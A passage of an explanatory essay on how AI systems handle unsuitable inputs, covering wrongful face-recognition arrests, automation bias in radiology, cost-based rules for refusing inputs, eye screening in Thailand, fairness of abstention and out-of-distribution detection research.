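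The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants, who gave whichever man had the 98 an average similarity of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.20 for the man with the 84. But the scores did not change whom they picked, and each man received about a third of the choices. Background information had more effect. Participants picked a man with convictions for similar crimes 51% of the time, and one who had been in prison at the time of the crime 26% of the time. The two tasks used men of different races, and most participants did badly on an attention check, so it isn't clear that a criminal record generally matters more than a score.

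When the candidate list did not include the right person, 74% of participants in the first task and 57% in the second still picked somebody. A search with an unsuitable photo, such as a lookalike's, can easily produce such a list. Some mistakes are obvious in an ordinary lineup because it includes people known to be innocent, but everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar faces of people who died before the crime, which would reveal when a reviewer was willing to pick anyone.

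Hua and colleagues showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether the two photos showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system, and could then change their minds. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but on the six pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on the viewing time.

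| Confidence in first answer | Switched to the system's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

These percentages include pairs on which the participant already agreed with the system, so they understate how often people switched when they disagreed with it. Still, people switched about equally often whether the system was right or wrong. They seem to have deferred when they were unsure, with little ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants could no longer see the photos when they made this decision, whereas a detective can usually look again.

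If uncertainty makes people defer, poor images should increase the system's influence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that masked faces had this effect in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. How software presents its answer may also matter. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), people who saw only "match" or "no match" were as accurate as those who saw a similarity score, but they leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

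Professionals also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

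The comparison is between mammograms with right suggestions and mammograms with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the system was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study that used a commercial tool and included unaided readings. Ten readers examined the same 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with it. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking found slightly fewer and shorter pauses on these images. But when the tool raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases, compared with 21% without it. In one example, the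 tool gave its false alarms scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured readers who had been suspicious of the same areas.

These experiments bear on unsuitable inputs only indirectly, because most of them test wrong advice about ordinary images. The radiologists had real mammograms and could in principle have found the right answer, whereas a reviewer with only a sketch lacks the evidence needed to correct the software. But a drawing is visibly odd, which might make people more suspicious than an ordinary photo would. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same candidate list and telling some that the probe was a photo and others that it was a sketch.

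### Trying again after a failed search

Operators may also have a motive to accept a poor result. The Harrelson search and the replacement of a suspect's eyes both followed searches that found nobody. An empty result can be correct, since the suspect may not be in the gallery, but it leaves a detective who has no other leads with nothing to pursue. A 2016 white paper from Vigilant Solutions, which sells face recognition to police, called the technology "part science and part art", using "art" to mean editing poor images to make possible matches more likely.

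Repeated attempts make a false match more likely. Suppose the suspect is not in the gallery and each search has a 10% chance of returning at least one wrong name above the threshold. After ten independent searches, the chance of at least one wrong name is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Edits of the same face are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with each different edit. If the detective stops at the first plausible candidate and reports only that search, the colleague who receives the name can't know that the nine earlier searches failed. Without a threshold, the detective can keep editing until one of the candidates looks right.

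Nobody has published a count of how often police do this, and a second attempt is not necessarily dishonest. But the detective has more to gain from a name than from another search with no match, and much of the harm from a wrong name falls on someone else. Dillon, for example, had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out of jail.

### When people catch bad results

People don't always accept a system's answer. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants were less accurate than the system alone, partly because they overruled some of its correct answers. Experience can also help people resist a system's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable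 fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

Radiologists may even be more likely to correct an AI's mistakes than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed a first reading by either AI or another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They had received a summary of the AI's common failures beforehand, which may have helped. They dismissed 63% of false alarms over large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

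Some police have learned from bad results, as the NYPD did with sketches. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which runs the state's face recognition system, also doubted in 2013 that sketch searches would succeed, although it still allowed them. Operators can easily see that a search has failed when it finds nobody, but they have a harder time learning from one that returns a convincing match to the wrong person, especially if they never find out that the person was innocent.

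The fifteen known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches. Police in Florida alone were running about 8,000 a month, according to a 2015 training document from Pinellas County. The total number of wrongful arrests is unknown, because a case is counted only if someone discovers the mistake and makes it public.

A weak lead may do little harm if police check it properly. Detectives in the Weidhofer case ruled out the man who resembled the composite, and the Jacksonville Beach police could have done the same with Dillon. They already had a licence plate search that had come back negative, and they could have compared his scar with the footage. According to the ACLU complaint, the suspect had probably ordered through an app or online, so the restaurant's records might have identified him without comparing faces.

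## Should a system refuse such inputs?

The face search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest apparently used an officer's poor photographs of a computer screen. If the software had refused them, police would have needed another way to find a suspect and might never have considered Dillon. Refusal here means withholding an answer because the input cannot support one, unlike a chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful.

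The argument for refusal has four premises: the answer is unreliable, the operator can't tell, the harm falls on other people, and the system is well placed to prevent it. Each premise is true of only some unsuitable inputs.

AI systems sometimes give good answers to unfamiliar inputs. Lunit's chest X-ray tool, which was built for adults, did fairly well on children's X-rays, though any bone age a system gives for a shoulder X-ray is wrong. Calling an answer unreliable requires an error rate for that kind of input, and often nobody has measured one.

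Operators can sometimes tell that an input is unlike those the system was built for. A detective who submits a sketch knows that it is a sketch, and one who pastes in another man's lips knows more about the picture than any software could. But they usually don't know how often the software fails on such pictures. A doctor with a skin photograph from Barcelona is worse off, because the doctor lacks this information too and the photograph doesn't look unusual.

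The harm often falls on others, as it did on Dillon, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to operators. But a refusal can also hurt people who had no say in it, such as a patient who goes home without a diagnosis.

A check built into the software runs every time, before anyone sees an answer that might influence them. BoneXpert's check should stop a shoulder X-ray, and it rejects very few X-rays of hands. But when a detective runs a face search with a sharp portrait of a lookalike, nothing in the image shows that the detective is looking for somebody else, so the face search software can't easily stop the search.

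### An official version of the argument

NIST endorsed a form of refusal in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The report's "knowledge limits" principle requires a system to operate only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it has enough confidence in its output. The report gives the example of a program that names bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species, the program should report that instead of guessing.

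An earlier draft, as reported in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), was weaker because it joined the two conditions with "or". A program that was 98% confident that an apple was a robin would have complied. The final version uses "and", which matters because classifiers can be highly confident about unfamiliar images. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles.

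NIST proposes the principle only for systems that are meant or required to be explainable, and Phillips and colleagues state that their principles do not cover how people use a system after deployment. They do note that the Federal Reserve treats errors in a model and use of the model beyond its limits as the two main sources of "model risk".

The principle also misses irrelevant inputs. A birdwatcher who saw one bird but uploads a sharp photo of a different one would meet both conditions, and the program would correctly name the bird in the photo, not the one the birdwatcher saw.

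### When is a refusal worth its cost?

"Sufficient confidence" needs a number. One way to choose it is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let C_r be the cost of refusing, C_e the cost of a wrong answer and p_err the probability that the answer is wrong, and suppose that a correct answer costs nothing. Answering then costs p_err × C_e on average, while refusing always costs C_r. The system should refuse when

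p_err > C_r / C_e

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the system should refuse when its chance of being wrong is above 1/20, or 5%. A skin classifier should then give its diagnosis when it is 96% confident and withhold it at 94%, provided the confidence is accurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to determine which side of the threshold it is on, not the exact probability.

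The answer depends heavily on whose harm is counted in the formula. Suppose a wrong name does 20 units of harm, 2 to the police and 18 to the person they arrest. Police who counted only the harm to themselves would set the threshold at 1/2 and accept names that were wrong up to half the time.

If a wrong name is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the rule would also reject most investigative face searches, including many with good photographs. In the earlier example with a gallery of a million strangers, 69% of the names were wrong even at a false match rate of one in a million. Acting on such a name is worthwhile only if a wrong one is less than about 1.45 times as bad as a refusal. That could be true if detectives check each name carefully before approaching anyone, but it was not true in Dillon's case.

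Chow's rule also assumes that p_err is right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) warns that the rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as nearly every real system does. The problem is worst for foreign inputs. Suppose a nurse gives photographs of two rashes to the classifier that can only answer hives, shingles or cellulitis. The first four rows of the table give the true probabilities for each photograph.

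| | Rash A | Rash B |
|---|---|---|
| Hives | 96% | 9.6% |
| Shingles | 2% | 0.2% |
| Cellulitis | 1% | 0.1% |
| Drug rash | 1% | 90.1% |
| Classifier's confidence in hives | 97% | 97% |
| True chance that "hives" is wrong | 4% | 90.4% |

Even a classifier that had learned the relative chances of its three diseases perfectly would give hives a 97% probability for both rashes, because 96/99 and 9.6/9.9 are equal. Its estimated chance of error would be 3%, below the 5% threshold, so it would answer "hives" both times. For rash B, the expected penalty for answering is 0.904 × 20, or about 18, compared with 1 for refusing. Changing the threshold can't help, since any threshold that allows an answer for rash A also allows one for rash B.

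Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a fixed confidence threshold can make arbitrarily bad decisions in this situation. They derive the best possible rule when some inputs are foreign, which is to refuse when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × [1 − max P_in(y|x)] + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

Here c_in is the penalty for refusing a familiar input and c_out the penalty for answering a foreign one. The square brackets contain the chance of error if the input is familiar. The fraction divides the input's frequency among foreign inputs by its frequency in the training distribution. For rash B the fraction would be large, and the system would refuse despite its confidence. If c_out is zero, the second term disappears and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

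Nobody knows P_out, the distribution of all the unsuitable inputs operators might submit, so developers have to estimate it or find a substitute, and their detectors make mistakes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) describes an older remedy, which is to set a separate threshold for each label. This can correct for a classifier that is overconfident about shingles, but it can't provide a threshold for drug rashes, because the classifier has no label for them.

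None of these formulas detects the lookalike either, because p_err covers only mistakes about who is in the photograph, not mistakes about whether that person is the suspect.

### Useful answers to unusual inputs

If systems refused everything unlike their training data, they would withhold many correct answers, including the adult chest tool's correct findings in children. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) also states that it remains largely unclear how much the scores detectors assign to unfamiliar inputs help ensure good performance on new kinds of data.

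This is a good objection to permanent refusal, but a weaker one to refusing until somebody has tested the system on the new kind of input. Agarwal and colleagues tested the chest tool on stored X-rays, so they could measure its errors without exposing any child to them.

Experts may also have sound reasons for an unusual search. A historian might use a face matcher to look for the sitter of an unsigned portrait in a collection of old photographs. The painting is out of distribution, and most of the candidates may be wrong. But the historian can check dates, clothing and letters, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. If a wrong candidate is 1.25 times as bad as a refusal, Chow's threshold for refusing is an 80% chance of error, so the search is worth running even if three candidates in four are wrong.

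A detective with a sketch might claim the same freedom based on professional experience. But the historian, unlike the detective, has independent evidence to check the candidates against and bears most of the consequences of a mistake. If a system makes exceptions, it should base them on those two conditions and not on the user's job title.

### Eye screening in Thailand

The best-documented case of refusals causing trouble comes from Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness. They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics.

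MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for a result. Google's software could give one in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

The software's developers had designed it to reject poor images to protect its accuracy. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image looked healthy, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it.

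Some of the rejected images must have been unreadable, so the rate of false refusals was lower than a fifth. The rejected images were ordinary retinal photographs of poor quality, not pictures of the wrong thing. But the burden came largely from what happened after a rejection. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the company's eye-screening system has screened more than 200,000 patients.

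In terms of Chow's rule, the new procedure lowered C_r, the penalty for refusing. A lower penalty justifies more refusals. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 while the penalty for a wrong answer stays at 20, the threshold for refusing drops from a 5% chance of error to 2.5%.

Too few refusals are also a problem. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports on a test of another AI system at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged the photographs of 50 out of 686 eyes unreadable. The AI rejected only 4 of those 50, and none of the 21 that had cataracts, which cloud the lens and can hide the retina. A refusal could have led a doctor to look at the eye and find the cataract.

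Published accuracy figures can hide both problems. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies of AI eye screening left unreadable images out of their results.

### Who gets refused

Refusals may help some groups more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues trained models on five collections of photos, X-rays and text, and withheld answers whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five as refusals increased, but the group for which each model was least accurate usually gained less. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, refusing half of all cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task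 was to identify hair colour in photos, accuracy for the worst group fell.

A system that refuses inputs only when its confidence is low can still make confident mistakes about one group. For example, a model trained to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays can learn to look for a chest tube, because doctors often treat the fluid with one. It may then confidently answer "no fluid" for a patient who has fluid but no tube, although this is the patient most likely to need treatment.

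When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, letting the models refuse inputs improved accuracy for all the groups. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't.

A system can also refuse some groups more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers software that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The software will tend to be less certain about groups with sparse credit histories. If it withholds uncertain predictions, more applicants from those groups will have to wait longer for a loan officer to decide. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, unless the lender can justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. They think it is legally safer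 to show the prediction with a yellow warning flag.

One argument against refusal is that withholding an uncertain prediction throws away information. That is plausible for a loan applicant with a short credit history, but a diagnosis from a blank image contains no information about the patient.

Refusal rates often differ between groups, but not always. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that track what pupils have learned abstained at similar rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender (19–22% of cases). The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the differences to how difficult the cases were, so it does not regard them as unfair.

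*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence thresholds disproportionately affect small subgroups. It proposes that a system abstain only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible answers. This prevents the system from refusing people merely because it has little data about people like them. The rule seems wrong for unfamiliar inputs, because the system would keep answering even though the lack of data is the reason for caution.

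A strict quality check may also refuse more patients in poorer countries, where specialists are scarcest. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* notes that eye screening in low- and middle-income countries is often done with handheld cameras and without dilating the pupils, which reportedly lowers the share of readable images by about 20%.

### Editing an image until it passes

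A refusal also gives operators a reason to alter the image. The Thai nurses sometimes edited rejected photographs, and New York detectives altered faces after failed searches. If a face matcher refused a sketch, a detective could have ChatGPT redraw it to get past the check. The refusal could then make matters worse, because a colleague reviewing the candidates might not realise that the picture began as a drawing.

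Explaining a refusal can help operators correct their input, but it can also help them get around the check. An honest operator who reads "This image appears to be a drawing" will know to look for a photograph, but one determined to use the drawing will know what to disguise. Phillips and colleagues mention a related risk, that describing a system's limits may expose its inner workings.

Developers can reduce the problem by recording every attempt, including refused ones, and by attaching the earlier versions of an image to any results. A reviewer would then see that a candidate appeared only after the fourth edit. This won't catch an image that somebody edited before first submitting it.

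### Responses short of refusal

A system can do several things between answering normally and refusing outright. Their value depends on whether the answer still carries some evidence.

| Response | Unfamiliar input, such as a child's X-ray in an adult tool | Irrelevant input, such as a lookalike's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a warning | Suitable if tests show that the answer is still informative | Unsuitable |
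| Answer without a score | Suitable if the score no longer has its usual meaning | Unsuitable |
| Request for a better input | Suitable if one exists | Suitable if the software or the operator can recognise the mismatch |
| Referral to a person | Suitable if that person has other evidence | Suitable only for spotting that the image is the wrong one |
| Override with a logged reason | Suitable for expert uses with independent checks | Creates a record but does not make the answer useful |

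Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is weak, and they become less effective when people see them often. Sargeant and colleagues discuss *State v Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, on condition that five written warnings accompany each report. They doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the program and the score influences them anyway.

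Removing the score would at least have kept "93% match" out of the report on Dillon. But it probably wouldn't make reviewers more careful, because people in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues leaned towards "match" when they saw no score.

Asking for a better input works well when the operator can supply one. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a clinic that screened 1,052 adults with software called IDx-DR. If the first photograph was unreadable, staff dilated the patient's pupils with eye drops, took another and ran the software again, with human review as a further step. Police who have only one pixelated image can't take another photograph, so asking them for a better one might only encourage them to edit the one they have.

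Referral helped in Thailand because the specialists had medical records and training that the software lacked, but a person who reviews candidates from a sketch search has only the sketch. Sargeant and colleagues note evidence that most lenders' overrides of a model's predictions are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged, so a human decision is not necessarily better. They suggest requiring decision-makers to document their reasons for an override. The same requirement would suit the historian, who could explain in a sentence why searching with a painting was reasonable.

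When an irrelevant input looks ordinary, the software cannot tell from the input alone that it is irrelevant, so it has to ask the operator. Before a face search, it could ask whether the picture shows the person the police want to identify and whether anyone has edited it. A detective who submitted Woody Harrelson's photograph in place of the suspect's would have to answer no to the first question, and the software could then decline to search. The detective could lie, but the false answer would be on record.

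## Can a system detect that an input is outside its training distribution?

Most detectors of out-of-distribution inputs compute one score for each input, usually from an existing classifier, and reject the input if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

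### What the standard scores measure

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016):

s(x) = the largest p_k

A classifier's top probability tends to be higher for ordinary inputs than for unfamiliar ones, although Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that this probability is misleading on its own. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the top probability as hard to beat for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

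In the cat-dog example, label scores of 4 and 1 gave the same 95% confidence as −6 and −9. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), separates these cases by leaving out the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In its simplest form, with the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

s(x) = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The first pair of label scores gives an energy score of 4.05 and the second gives −5.95, so energy measures how strongly the classifier responds to an image with any of its labels. A foreign image can also produce a strong response. For example, when the drug rash became more extensive and its label scores doubled, its energy score would have risen from 3.2 to 6.0, making the image look more familiar.

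Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes just before the label scores. As Li and colleagues describe, Kimin Lee and three co-authors proposed in 2018 to measure how far these features are from those of the training images:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the feature list for the input, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The result is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the class average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/2² = 1, but an image 2 units away on only the second has 2²/0.5² = 16. The formula fits best if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of features, but Abdelzad, Czarnecki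 and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* that nothing guarantees this.

A density model needs no labels. It estimates p(x), how probable an input is under the training distribution, and flags improbable inputs. But an improbable input may still come from the training distribution. A detector needs the ratio between the input's probability under the training distribution and its probability under the foreign one, and p(x) is only the first of these. Li and colleagues use an example in which ordinary inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable as ordinary inputs, but 2 is about 7 times more likely to occur among the foreign inputs than among the ordinary ones,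 while −2 is about 400 times more likely to occur among the ordinary ones.

A more accurate density model can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of an image classifier and reduced the density model's accuracy in steps. Detection improved at every step. Abdelzad and colleagues note that density models sometimes rate images from outside the training distribution as more probable than images from inside it.

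### Why an airplane can pass for a cat

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what separates either animal from an airplane. Suppose it has learned to associate pointed outlines with cats and rounded ones with dogs. An airplane's nose, wings and tail could then produce a high score for cat and a low one for dog. The classifier's confidence and the energy score would both be high, and the airplane's features might also be close to a cat's.

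They tested a similar case by training a classifier on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks to about 95% accuracy, then showing it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. This means a random image from the familiar classes would score as more familiar than a random dog image 53.7% of the time, barely above chance. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats.

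Three classes are very few, so Li and colleagues also examined four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. They took foreign images from three other collections and trained a simple linear classifier, which they called an oracle, to tell the features of ordinary images from those of foreign ones. A real detector can't be trained this way, because its developers don't know which foreign images will arrive. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder foreign images from ordinary ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that no method that uses these features can reduce the remaining error.

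That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a linear oracle can draw only a flat boundary and this one used only the features just before the labels. A curved boundary or an earlier part of the network might do better. In 2019, Abdelzad and colleagues had proposed a detector that uses an early layer, reasoning that a network's last layers keep what separates the classes and may lose what identifies the training data as a whole. They report substantially better results than earlier methods. They need some foreign images to choose the layer, but for one classifier the same layer was best with all four foreign collections they tried.

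When Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for detecting a particular foreign collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one classifier, the features that helped most with one collection worsened detection on the other two. A developer would have to know what operators will submit before choosing the features.

A model's confidence can be low on ordinary inputs and high on foreign ones. ImageNet photos that show several objects are ordinary inputs, but they get low confidence because more than one label is correct. Scores based on the labels separated these photos from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a test of 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

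Li and colleagues got even worse figures in a test with text. They used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The same kind of threshold accepted more than 95% of examples from another collection, SNLI. This part of the test is less convincing because SNLI has the same three labels. The model may well have classified many of its examples correctly, and rejecting those would have been a mistake.

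Larger models help because they learn more varied features, but the improvement is slow. The largest model Li and colleagues tested, pretrained on images from across the internet, still had more than 5% error with the oracle on the hardest foreign collection. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every model size. Training a classifier on more ordinary data can even weaken detectors that rely on disagreement between several plausible versions of it, because the versions converge and may all give a foreign image the same wrong label.

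Li and colleagues do not think that adding foreign examples to the training data solves the problem either, because these cover only some of the inputs that might arrive. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### What newer detectors have improved

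Developers have kept looking for better scores. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, do not respond to Li and colleagues directly, but their method addresses one of the same weaknesses. A label's score depends only on the part of the feature list z that points in the direction of that label's weights, w. They split the list into that part and a residual:

z = z∥ + z⊥, where z∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

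For example, suppose the weights for "cat" are (1, 0). Images with features (3, 4) and (3, −4) both get a cat score of 3, and their residuals are (0, 4) and (0, −4). If the residuals of real cats usually point towards (0, 1), the second image stands out despite having the same score. CORE calculates the cosine between an image's residual and the average residual direction for its predicted class, puts the cosine and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them.

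Across five combinations of classifier and training data, CORE averaged an AUROC of 0.849, the highest of the 17 detectors compared. The 2016 confidence score averaged 0.792. The residual alone did slightly better than energy alone, so classifiers retain some useful information that their labels don't reflect.

With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, CORE still accepted 59.2% of foreign ones, an improvement on the confidence score's 71.0%. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that the residual works less well when foreign images closely resemble the training classes, because the residuals of both then point in similar directions. CORE could therefore still accept dogs that look like cats to the classifier.

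Their comparison also shows that a detector can transfer poorly between classifiers. ASH, which sets weak internal activations to zero, had an AUROC of 0.837 with one ImageNet classifier but 0.368 with another, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. A hospital that added a well-reviewed detector to its own model could not assume that it would perform as well as it did in published tests.

*TriScore* (2026) combines three scores and compares the combined score with 15 earlier detectors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a benchmark for 21 detectors from verified labelling errors in ImageNet's test images.

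A flawed benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents and traces the low score to a mistake in the test. Memos, the class meant to be out of distribution, had been part of the training data. Removing them and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911.

With that mistake corrected, Balachandran tested detectors in 19 settings. A classifier trained on labelled foreign examples separated them from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained only on ordinary data did as well. This supports Li and colleagues' point about choosing features without knowing what will arrive. It gives less support to their claim about missing information, since the classifier trained on foreign examples could find the information in most of these settings.

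### When can a detector be learned at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine mathematically whether any training method could succeed using ordinary data alone. They measure a detector's performance by its risk, the average penalty for its mistakes:

R = (1 − π) × R_in + π × R_out

R_in is the average penalty on ordinary inputs, R_out the average penalty on foreign ones, and π the unknown share of foreign inputs. Detection is learnable if there is a training method for which

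expected R after n examples − lowest achievable R ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

The same sequence ε(n) must work for every pair of ordinary and foreign distributions under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that if every possible pair is allowed, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases.

One obstacle is overlap between ordinary and foreign inputs. Suppose a photograph could show either hives, which the skin classifier was trained on, or a drug rash, which it wasn't. The best detector accepts the photograph if drug rashes are rare and rejects it if they are common. But the training data contain no drug rashes, so a detector can't learn from the data how common they are. The theorem applies when the two kinds of input overlap, but one available detector could handle all the ordinary inputs perfectly and another could handle all the foreign ones perfectly.

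Fang and colleagues also prove that, even without overlap, no method can learn detection for every pair of distributions if three conditions hold: the family of possible detectors has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), any input can be rejected by at least one detector in the family, and there is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a detector can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first condition.

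For standard fully connected networks, they prove that detection across non-overlapping pairs is learnable for some network size exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. The theorem guarantees success only with enough data and a large enough network, which could be far more than anyone can obtain. It also assumes that rejecting an ordinary input is at least as bad as giving it the wrong label. That assumption fails in the earlier example of medical refusals, where a wrong diagnosis was 20 times as bad as a refusal.

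In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended the results to detectors judged by AUC (also called AUROC) and again found both possible and impossible cases. Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), where they let the number of examples needed vary with the distribution instead of requiring one limit that works for all distributions. The table combines their results with those of Fang and colleagues.

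| Assumption about ordinary and foreign inputs | Learnable from ordinary data alone? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap, and the number of possible inputs is finite | Yes, with a large enough network and the assumption about costs |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes, but the amount of data needed may have no fixed limit |
| They never overlap, and the probabilities of one kind vary smoothly | Yes, with the same reservation about data |

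These theorems don't rule out useful detectors. A car submitted to a face matcher is probably far enough from a face to satisfy the condition in the fourth row. Inputs closer to the training distribution are harder to detect because they may overlap with ordinary ones, and Fang and colleagues don't settle when detecting them is feasible. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

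### Checking for a known problem

A developer who knows which mistakes operators are likely to make can build an input gate, a separate check that accepts or rejects an input before the system releases the main model's answer. For example, a gate for a bone-age program only has to determine whether an image shows a usable hand. Its developers can collect X-rays of shoulders and chests as counterexamples, which avoids much of the difficulty of detecting every kind of unfamiliar input.

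Some input checks need no machine learning. Medical image files usually carry a header that records the type of scan and sometimes the body part, and software can compare this with what the program accepts. The header may be empty or wrong, so it is still useful to check the image itself, as BoneXpert does when it searches for the bones of the hand.

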